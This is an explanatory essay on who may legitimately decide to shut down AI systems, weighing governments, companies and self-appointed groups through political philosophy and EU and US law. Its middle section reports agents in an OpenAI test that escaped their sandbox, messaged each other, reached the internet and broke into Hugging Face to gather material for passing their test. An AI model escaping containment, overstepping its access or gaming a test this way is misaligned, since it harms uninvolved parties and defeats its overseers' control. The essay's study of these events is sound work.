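# Who should decide to shut down AI: governments, companies or self-appointed groups

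## What is a shutdown decision, and who could make one?

A shutdown decision is a decision to stop, withdraw or restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the training of a new one, a company that builds such systems, or a whole line of development. Engineers routinely make small ones, such as ending a test that has gone wrong. Larger ones affect people who had no say in them, as when customers lose a service, a company loses income, or a country gives up a technology that its rivals may keep. The largest would concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June 2026 an order from the United States government led Anthropic to take two models offline. In July OpenAI shut down one of its own models after copies of it had broken into another company's computers. Whether someone has the right to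 make such a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is wise.

### Objects and degrees of stopping

The smallest shutdown ends a single running copy of a model, which its operator can stop like any other computer program. Stopping a released model is a bigger step, because it cuts off every customer at once. Ending a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, takes nothing away from present users, but it delays or prevents whatever good or harm the finished model would have done. A government might also close a company, or a group of governments might halt frontier development everywhere. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes something close to that last step, a cap on the computing power that any developer may use. ControlAI expects the cap to halt only the most dangerous work and leave 99% of useful development alone, but gives no calculation for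 that figure.

Stopping also comes in degrees. Throttling keeps a system running but limits what it does or who can use it. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, filters diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Withdrawal takes a model out of use entirely, though it may last only a few weeks. A pause is meant to end once stated conditions are met, so someone has to set the conditions and someone has to judge whether the developer has met them. A ban has no set end, so lifting it takes a new decision.

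These distinctions matter because a person can have the authority to shut down one object but not another, or to shut it down to one degree but not another. Hardly anyone thinks an engineer needs parliament's approval to stop a test that is going wrong, but that does not mean the engineer or their employer has the authority to close down AI research across a country.

### Three kinds of decider

A political decision is one that a legislature, agency, court or treaty body makes under public authority. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes an example from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

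A business decision is one that a company's executives, board, trustees or owners make about something the company controls. OpenAI made one on 25 July 2026, when it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible for that month's break-in.

The remaining kind of decider is the self-appointed group, meaning people who try to impose a stop on others without public office, legal authority or control of the system. For example, a few people might cut the power to a data centre because they believe that the training run inside it will end in catastrophe. Even if they are sincere, expert and right about the danger, they are self-appointed because nobody authorised them to decide and the machines are not theirs.

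Self-appointed groups, as a category, include only private people who impose a stop on AI themselves. ControlAI is a private group that wants governments to have the means of shutting AI systems down, but it falls outside the category because it tries to persuade governments to act. A researcher who publishes evidence that a system is dangerous also falls outside it.

Much of the dispute involves three further terms: legitimacy, vigilantism and civil disobedience. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from having the power to do so or being correct. A court that mistakenly convicts an innocent defendant has still acted within its authority, while a crowd that locks up a guilty man has no authority to hold him. Vigilantism is the private use or threat of force to impose an outcome that the law reserves for public authorities. Civil disobedience is public, non-violent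 law-breaking meant to change a law or policy, usually by people who accept the penalty. Protesters who sit down in a company's doorway, wait for the police and demand a new law are practising civil disobedience. Someone who threatens the company's engineers until they abandon a project is a vigilante. A blockade can be hard to classify because the protesters may hope to persuade a legislature or may intend to keep the staff out until the work stops.

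The claim under examination is that governments answerable to the public have the right to make shutdown decisions, as do companies deciding about their own systems, but self-appointed private groups and individuals do not. Showing who has this right does not prove who lacks it, or the reverse. Even if vigilantism is always wrong, a company's board might have no right to settle questions that affect everybody, and a critic could say that the founders of AI companies appointed themselves too. Someone could also accept that governments and boards should decide in ordinary times, but still hold that private people may step in when both have failed.

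### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

One case shows how these roles can divide. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and left off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use software tools as well as write text. By Perez's account, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for information that would help them pass the test, and no human had directed them to Hugging Face.

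Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how automated monitoring flagged the intrusion and how staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

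OpenAI did not know at first that its own models were the source either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The agents were still running then. They spent 13 to 19 July working their way into Hugging Face's internal networks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to start ending the test runs, and on 20 July its staff compared findings with Hugging Face and linked the runs to the incident. A day later, OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its infrastructure.

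Two companies therefore acted to stop the agents, about a week apart. Hugging Face drove them out of its own systems, which was all it had the means or the right to do. OpenAI stopped the activity at its source. It ended the test runs first, then, by 23 July, all work it knew of on that family of models, and on 25 July all training and use of the model itself. It later paused some of its other training as well. Each company made a business decision about property it controlled.

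Public authorities played no visible part in either. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was following events on 23 July, after the intrusion had ended. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment. Perez attributes the stop at Hugging Face to the firm's own defences, not to any dedicated AI law. None of these accounts mentions a court order, a regulator's instruction or a protest group affecting the outcome.

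The case gives some support to the idea that companies can stop their own systems, but more to the worry that they will do so late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

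The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported an even earlier sign, found by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He traced suspicious activity by the agents on Hugging Face back to 13 May, and argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this activity in time. His claim is plausible, though nobody can check it. The researchers who reviewed his evidence found no sign that the May activity had led to a breach.

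Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an outside review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the advice of 27 June to let the run continue and the shutdown that began on 19 July, the two events most relevant to judging how well a company decides to stop.

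### The ability to stop and the authority to stop

A kill switch is the technical ability to disable an AI system. Much of the public debate conflates that ability with the authority to use it. Digital Journal's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic co-founder had told the BBC that kill switches may need to become mandatory, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act has been before Congress since July 2026. Requiring every model to have an off switch would not settle who is allowed to use it. ControlAI uses the term more broadly, for a set of procedures by which companies, governments and perhaps several countries together could shut systems down quickly, so its definition at least includes who might decide.

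Perez divides a shutdown decision into four questions: what people can technically stop and with what side effects, who may order the stop and over whose objection, what evidence is enough to justify it, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the evidence. All four are easy to answer for an escalator, because the red button works, anyone present may press it, the danger is plain to see, and recognising it takes no expertise. Even so, Perez describes a fatal accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 in which riders who were able and allowed to stop the escalator walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it.

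With AI, different people tend to have the ability to shut a system down, the authority to do so, and the knowledge that it may be necessary. In the June case, Anthropic had the ability to cut off access, the government claimed the authority to order it, and the two disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough. In July, OpenAI had both the ability and the authority to end its tests but did not understand what was happening, while Hugging Face knew it was under attack but had no power over the source. Wiedermann-Moeller had knowledge but neither ability nor authority, and a well-designed system would give people like him someone to tell.

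The gap can also exist within a single company. The responders of 27 June could presumably have ended the run, but they judged that they didn't need to. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to carry out such shutdowns without waiting for a person, which would leave the authority with whoever wrote the software's instructions.

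Perez also tried to measure how often each element is missing. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, it was mostly legal authority; someone could have intervened, but no one was clearly authorized to. For physical harms and harms involving agents, it was mostly technical capacity. The percentages warrant some caution because language models classified the cases and the database includes only reported harms. The broader finding that authority and ability can be missing separately does not depend on the exact numbers.

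Copies of a model limit the power of any government, company or group to shut it down. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. During the July incident, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safety filters blocked the material, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This greatly helped the defenders, but it also meant that the model's developer could not have switched it off, and the same would be true if an attacker downloaded the weights.

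Even a model that never leaves its developer can be hard to stop completely. On 29 July, four days after OpenAI had ended all training and use of the July model, it found and shut down another version from the same family. Once outsiders have copies of a model, through publication or theft, a company can withdraw only its own service. A government can ban use of the other copies and pressure the data centres that run them, but it has to find them first. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon.

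Published software already poses a version of this problem. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is a freely available program that uses a language model to automate cyberattacks. If the model behind an attack runs on a company's servers, that company can refuse to serve the attacker, but nobody can recall the program itself.

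## What gives anyone the right to make this decision for others?

Suppose someone can stop a frontier training run and has good reason to think it dangerous. Whether they may stop it is a question of authority, which philosophers distinguish from expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a speed limit gives drivers a duty to do something. Drivers have that duty even if they think the limit is too low. An AI researcher's warning that a model is dangerous is like the diagnosis, while a shutdown order is like the speed limit.

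Whoever orders an AI to be shut down needs both legitimacy and authority. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* distinguishes the two: a state is legitimate if the process behind its laws makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands can create duties. The Commerce Department claimed both when it gave Anthropic its order in June 2026. A person who cuts the power to a data centre commands nobody, but still needs permission to use force against other people's property.

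### Why private judgement gives way to common rules

In *Two Treatises of Government*, the English philosopher John Locke imagined people living without a government, a condition he called the state of nature. Each person may protect his own life, liberty and possessions, and may judge and punish anyone who breaks a moral law that Locke thought applied to everyone. This works badly because each person judges his own case. People therefore give the power to judge and punish to a community, which resolves their quarrels by "settled standing rules" that are the same for all. Anyone who joins and then keeps punishing others as he sees fit has taken back a power he gave up. Someone who disables a data centre because he thinks its owner threatens his life does this, because he makes the accusation, decides that it is true and carries out the punishment himself.

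Locke objected just as strongly to rulers who answer to no judge. He argued that a king's subjects are then still in the state of nature in relation to him, and worse off than before because he now has the power of a state. People who accept such a king, he wrote, guard against polecats and foxes but are content "to be devoured by lions". This means a government that wants to stop an AI system must act under general rules and let the company appeal to someone other than the official who gave the order.

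Locke based the right to govern on consent, which is the weakest part of his theory because hardly anyone has ever consented to a government. He replied that people can consent tacitly. David Hume objected that a man carried onto a ship against his will does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when the alternative is a stormy sea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By the same reasoning, the public has not accepted the risks of frontier AI by using chatbots, since refusing to use one protects nobody from an accident at a laboratory.

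Many later philosophers have grounded the state's authority in what it does. On this view, some ends, such as physical security or a working justice system, are so urgent that a state may pursue them without everyone's agreement. Preventing an AI catastrophe would plausibly qualify. But good results do not seem to be enough to give a state authority. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour and governs the inhabitants well. He expects most people to feel that it still has no right to rule them. Defenders of the approach reply that people feel this way because real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence. If Simmons is right, a group that prevented a disaster by seizing a data centre would still have no right to run it.

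Immanuel Kant's objection to private judgement applies even when the judge is unbiased. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, calls it the problem of unilateral choice. Particular people have to make, apply and enforce laws, and it is unclear why their choices should bind anyone else. Kant held that only the united will of the people can make law, because a person who decides for someone else may always wrong them, while nobody wrongs himself by what he decides about himself. An official can therefore bind others only by acting for everyone, through a public office and under public law.

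Kant's argument would hold even against a perfectly impartial expert, though Locke's would lose much of its force. However wise the expert, she would still be one person imposing her will on everyone else. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to justify a private shutdown by pure motives or good research.

### Being right and being in charge

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asked how anything could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer was that authority is a service to the person who has to obey. One person has authority over another if the other would better act on the reasons he already has by following that person's directions than by weighing those reasons himself. For example, citizens already have reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, and a tax authority helps them by working out how much each should pay. Taxpayers then follow its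 instructions instead of their own calculations.

Raz's account of authority fits AI regulation quite well. Developers already have reason not to endanger the public, but money may bias their judgement, and each may hesitate to stop while its rivals carry on. A regulator that judged the danger better, or that could make them all stop together, would have authority over them on that subject. Raz thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, and perhaps the main one. He also thought that authority can be limited to particular subjects. A regulator that is good at judging the risk of cyberattacks gains no authority over matters that it understands less well than the people it regulates do.

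If better judgement were enough for authority, a sufficiently well-informed activist might have authority over a laboratory. Stephen Darwall raised a similar worry using the example of a financial adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience even if the client would do better to follow every instruction. Thomas Christiano used a harsher case, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else they might appoint. He slows production most by following orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. Raz's defenders can add conditions, such as requiring an authority to be trustworthy, or distinguish the power to create duties from a right to rule. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's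 account also leaves out something about democracy, because the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain why people should comply with them.

Even without those objections, Raz's account of authority offers little support to people who would stop AI by force. A regulator can coordinate developers because they expect one another to obey it. Saboteurs who attack one company don't create that expectation, so its rivals have no reason to stop.

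*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) gives the most direct argument against treating knowledge as a right to rule. Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which they are, but he argues that this knowledge doesn't settle who should rule. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to anyone who makes it is "what makes you boss?" He points out that doctors know more than their patients, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

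Estlund argues that a justification for coercion must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view among the people who must obey. Even if the pope really did know God's will, he says, it would not follow that anyone could force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. But the justification does not have to satisfy racists who believe they were born to rule others, because that belief is unreasonable.

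Claims about catastrophic AI risk do not currently meet that standard. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to a *Las Vegas Review-Journal* editorial that the Times Leader reprinted in September 2026. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. One false alarm about spam is weak evidence about extinction, and Hubinger may well be right. But a reasonable person can doubt him, and on Estlund's account that is enough to prevent his expertise from giving him, or anyone who agrees with him, authority over others.

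In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the philosopher David Estlund argued against a proposal to give economists extra votes. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists' judgement is better for everyone, he argued, and the proposal fails for that reason even if the doubters are wrong. In the same exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) replied to Estlund that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspected that Estlund's standard of acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan's objection is stronger when a mistake could kill everybody, because the doubters themselves might then die if their reasonable doubt is respected. But someone would still have to identify who knows best, and rival experts would each claim that they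 do.

Estlund defends democracy partly by the quality of its decisions. If only fairness mattered, he says, people could flip a coin and save the cost of an election. They prefer voting and debate partly because they expect those to produce better decisions than chance does. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly run trial tends to reach the right verdict, and its verdict binds even when it is wrong. A jailer may not free a convict he privately thinks is innocent, and nobody may punish a defendant the jury has acquitted. Estlund argues that democratic laws bind for the same reason, within limits. In his theory, even people who never agreed to these laws have a duty to obey them, because it would have been wrong to refuse agreement to a procedure that all reasonable people can see is decent.

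The comparison fits AI only in part, because a jury hears evidence on a particular charge and decides. No legislature has held anything like a trial on whether frontier development should continue, and lawmakers' silence can't easily be treated as a verdict. Someone who stops a training run that no public body has examined is therefore acting without a public decision, whereas a vigilante who ignores an acquittal overrules one. Estlund's argument still counts against stopping the run this way, because everyone has reason to support setting up a decent procedure for such cases where none exists, and a private attack does not provide one.

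Christiano puts more weight on equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think a full right to rule requires rulers and subjects to recognise each other as free and equal. It also lists him among those who see democratic government itself as an end that justifies authority. A group that overrides everyone else's judgement fails the requirement of mutual recognition even if its decision is good, and so does a company that settles a matter for the whole public by itself.

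### The case for each decider

Governments have the best claim where the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. A customer can cancel a subscription to an unreliable AI product, but people living near a hospital can't opt out of the harm if an escaped agent disables it. Somebody has to decide for them, and they had no part in choosing the companies or self-appointed groups, but they had some part in choosing their government. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, said in September 2026 that companies produce and governments have a duty of care. The argument is weaker when harm crosses borders, because an American government answers to American voters, while a failure at an American laboratory could harm people anywhere.

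Companies can appeal to property rights. Locke argued that a man comes to own the acorns he gathers or the field he tills by adding his labour, without having to ask everyone else first. A developer could say the same of a model it has built, and add that its engineers understand the model better than any official does. Czerniawski draws the practical conclusion in The Blaze that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is free to slow down if he wants to, and everyone else should be free to keep building.

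That reasoning strongly supports a company's right to stop its own system, subject to its promises to customers, but gives much weaker support to a right to keep running it regardless of what others think. Locke's account of property requires that a man's taking leave "enough, and as good" for others. He says nobody loses when a man drinks from a river, because the whole river remains. If a model carried a real chance of disaster, running it would make other people less safe, so the river comparison would no longer be fair. Locke also recognised that once people live under a government, its laws set the limits of property.

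Self-appointed groups would have to justify a shutdown as defence of others. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* allows anyone to help defend a person whose life an aggressor threatens, but it limits when force may be used. Someone whose belongings have all been stolen must go to the law, but someone attacked on the road for a horse or coat may kill the thief, because the law cannot step in soon enough and could not restore a lost life. The right to use force ends once the attack is over.

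Locke's argument appeals to people who expect an AI catastrophe because the harm, like the traveller's death on the road, would be irreparable. The comparison is otherwise poor. The danger from a training run has to be predicted, whereas the traveller can see the thief. Even a reckless developer lacks the settled intent to take someone's life that Locke's aggressor has. Training runs also last long enough for people to go to a court, a regulator or a newspaper. The argument works best for someone on the spot who sees an agent breaking into a hospital's computers and shuts it down, which few people would call vigilantism.

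Locke allowed one further exception, for cases where courts exist but deny justice through open corruption. He thought the victims were then back in a state of war and could only "appeal to heaven". Each person must judge in his own conscience whether the courts have failed this badly, which is the kind of private judgement that government was supposed to replace. People who break the law over AI sometimes have this kind of institutional failure in mind, but such a claim needs much stricter conditions than Locke supplied.

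### Testing the claims

A government, company or group has a stronger claim to make this decision for others if it has a mandate from the people affected, knows enough to decide well, answers to someone for its mistakes, lets others appeal and can reverse its decision.

Elected governments have the strongest mandate, though a general election gives voters only a crude say on AI. A company's board has a mandate from its owners, limited to the company's affairs. A self-appointed group speaks for its members at most, even if the public doesn't object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer against theories of tacit consent. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting date and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. If a window washer swings in and proposes the same date, their silence doesn't count as agreement, because he had no standing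 to ask.

Companies know the most about their own systems, but their advantage is smaller than they might claim. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to understand its own agents, yet its staff misjudged an alarm in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Knowledge is also less useful when the people who have it have a stake in the decision. Locke argued, in a passage reprinted in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Founding Documents*, that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. Governments have less of a stake in any one product, but they also have much less technical skill. An executive order calls on frontier companies to give the US government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, and Ramos argues that assessing a model in so short a time would take massive public expertise. Outsiders may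 include excellent scientists, but they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory.

Voters can remove a government, and courts can hold officials to the law. A company answers to its owners, its customers and anyone with grounds to sue it, so the general public has the least influence over it despite bearing the widest risks. Secretive groups answer to nobody until the police find them. All these forms of accountability apply after a decision has been made, so they help little if a mistake kills everyone who could enforce them.

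Governments, companies and self-appointed groups differ more sharply in how far people can appeal their decisions. A company that receives an official order can usually challenge it in court. A customer who objects when a company withdraws a model can complain or go elsewhere, but a member of the public who objects when the company keeps a model running can do little beyond suing or lobbying. Sabotage allows no appeal, because the saboteur acts before anyone can object.

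A company or government that pauses a system by mistake loses some time and money but can switch it back on. Burning down a building is harder to put right, and a killing cannot be undone. Continuing can also be irreversible, if a model escapes or a developer publishes weights that nobody can recall. This difference between pausing and continuing is a good reason to let authorised bodies order short stops on incomplete evidence, but it does not give anyone else the authority to order them.

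### Are AI companies self-appointed too?

Nobody elected the founders of AI companies either. Calling people self-appointed only if they impose a shutdown on others excludes these companies by definition, even though they can impose a risk on others. Some of the people building frontier AI believe it could kill everyone. They have gone ahead on their own judgement that the benefits are worth the danger, or that a worse company would build it otherwise. The public gave them no mandate and has no way to opt out. If a saboteur who destroys some machines is wrong because he decides for others without authority, then developers do the same thing on a far larger scale by risking people's lives.

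Each of the theories gives this objection some support. Locke would see a company that certifies its own safety as a judge in its own case, and Kant would see it as one private will deciding the fate of others. A developer that claims its greater knowledge of AI qualifies it to choose how much risk humanity should take commits Estlund's fallacy, as does an activist who makes the same claim. Brilmayer's window washer example also applies, because a company that announces plans to build machines more capable than any human, and hears few objections, has not obtained anyone's consent.

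Defenders of AI companies can reply that the companies act lawfully. In a free society, people may generally do what the law does not forbid, and they do not need a public vote to open a factory or fly an aeroplane. This answers anyone who claims that any citizen may punish AI developers as outlaws. But it does not show that the public has approved the risk, because a legislature may have failed to ban something because of slowness, ignorance or lobbying. People in other countries also had no part in making that law.

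Property rights are a more limited justification. A company that owns a computer has the right to decide what the computer does, up to the point where it endangers other people. Similarly, owning a chemical plant gives the owner a claim against a stranger who wants to smash the equipment, but it has never given the owner the right to decide how much poison to release.

A better reply is that companies act under rules that can change. A legislature can ban a kind of training, and a company that obeys the law will stop, much as Anthropic complied with the June order. The saboteur does not wait for a rule and will not accept one that goes against him. This difference matters, but it depends on how the company behaves. A developer that evaded a valid order, or bought enough influence to prevent one, would lose most of its advantage over the saboteur. The reply also depends on lawmakers acting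 in time to prevent a catastrophe.

These replies justify denying private people a general right to shut companies down, but they do not establish a company's right to decide how much danger everyone else must accept. The objection that companies are self-appointed therefore strengthens governments' claim to decide. It does little to support saboteurs, because they also act without a mandate.

### Public positions in 2025 and 2026

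Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, go further than most in denying companies a say. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that reflects their views as of 2025, they call for a globally coordinated halt and say that developers should have neither a veto nor a vote. They also argue that no chief executive could bring about a halt anyway, because if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, its backers might replace him, and if he succeeded, another company would carry on. They want policymakers to consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring instead of developers. Denying companies a veto is easier to defend than refusing to hear them, since a government that ignored the people who built a system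 might stop the wrong part of it.

In September 2026 Amodei called for frontier developers to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed that the warnings deserved attention but opposed letting the companies write the safeguards. Common Dreams reported that Greer wanted Congress to act after listening to independent experts, civil society and the communities that AI affects most. Ramos welcomed Amodei's appeal but objected that an industry body would give companies too much influence over their own oversight. She argued that if governments called for the slowdown, people would no longer suspect the companies of serving themselves.

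Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, took nearly the opposite view. He told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to write the rules, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with industry. Common Dreams took him to favour self-regulation, but a partnership still leaves Congress some part. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that by Johnson's reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aeroplanes. He said members did not need computer science degrees to see that companies should be able to turn off systems that go rogue. Lieu has the stronger argument. Johnson is right that people at the frontier know more, but legislatures routinely hire or consult experts and still make the decisions themselves.

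President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president has an electoral mandate, which no company or protest group can claim. But Trump's guardrail is one man's judgement, and Locke objected to unchecked rulers because their subjects had no settled rule to rely on and nobody to appeal to.

Other critics distrusted the slowdown because companies had asked for it. The *Review-Journal* editorial in the Times Leader called it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. The editorial predicted that new rules would give the leading companies a near-permanent place at the top and perhaps some protection from liability. Czerniawski argued in The Blaze that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can, and warned against letting "unelected experts" decide what Americans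 may build. He wanted companies to answer for concrete failures, such as badly isolated test environments.

Capture is common enough to take seriously, though neither article shows that it has happened here. The concern is also about who writes the rules. Greer and Ramos share the suspicion of the companies' motives but conclude that public institutions should take over the companies' work, while the *Review-Journal* and Czerniawski conclude that governments should be slow to restrict anyone. Czerniawski's remark about unelected experts would apply equally to the executives who now decide how fast to build.

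## What can governments already order stopped?

Public authorities can already order some AI systems stopped. The European Union (EU) and a few Asian countries have written such powers into their AI laws, while other governments have to rely on laws about exports, consumers or public safety. The powers differ in who decides, what evidence they need, what must stop and who can appeal. Few include a process for allowing a stopped system to restart.

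### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and agents, off the European market. Under the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the power takes effect. Perez points out that a provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

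The Commission can gather evidence before it acts. It can demand documents under *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk), but must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk), it can also have independent experts evaluate the model and can request access to the model, including its source code. An alert from a panel of scientists may prompt such an evaluation. The AI Office, the Commission's own AI unit, may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.

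Most of these steps are optional. The Commission can demand safety measures because of a risk to the whole EU only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal, the most drastic measure, has only the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A court might well still expect similar evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate.

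Article 93 has no appeal procedure of its own. Under the EU treaties, a company can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision that binds it, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The AI Act also lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Article 93 sets no procedure for returning a withdrawn model to the market either. The closest thing to one is the binding promises a provider can make, but their purpose is to avoid a withdrawal rather than end one.

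The withdrawal power also covers only a model's presence on the market. It would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test.

A separate part of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign people who can press the button, and must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. No public authority may press the button, as Perez notes, and the Act does not define a safe state. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

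National regulators can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply, and if it doesn't, regulators can restrict or withdraw the system themselves. That deadline is reasonable for a biased hiring tool but far too long for an agent that is already inside someone else's network.

### The United States

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system, though bills before Congress would create that power. The main federal policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to test models' hacking abilities in secret, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to those models.

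The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval for developing or releasing a model, but it also does not promise that the government will never stop one. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) limits this disclaimer to one section and, in another, preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress compare the two approaches. It also warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

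The government used export controls to act against Anthropic. A memo by the Institute for Law & AI, which predates the current administration, explains why a trade rule can affect a chatbot. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and data need a licence before they go abroad, and "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can restrict exports on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and officials can act without publishing their evidence, as they did in June. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so a company's practical options are to apply for a licence or negotiate. The company can resume operation when the department grants the licence or lifts the restriction.

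Export controls are poorly suited to stopping dangerous AI. They restrict foreigners' access, so a company that could sort its users by nationality could keep offering the same model to Americans. They also generally exempt software that anyone may download and share, which makes them weak against open-weight models. The same rules limit sales of advanced chips to China, which can slow the development of new models there but does not shut down existing ones.

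Emergency economic powers have a similar foreign focus. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The restrictions last until the president lifts them or the emergency ends. Judges usually defer to the president on whether an emergency exists, but they enforce the statute's limits. In 2020 federal courts blocked Trump's attempt to use the act against TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of information. An American company serving American customers would have an even stronger case against such an order.

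In its memo, the Institute for Law & AI also considered the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry. In theory, a president could use it to make companies put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thought this unlikely, because it would be a more aggressive use of the act than any before. It gave the act's expiry date as September 2025, so a president could rely on it now only if Congress has since extended it.

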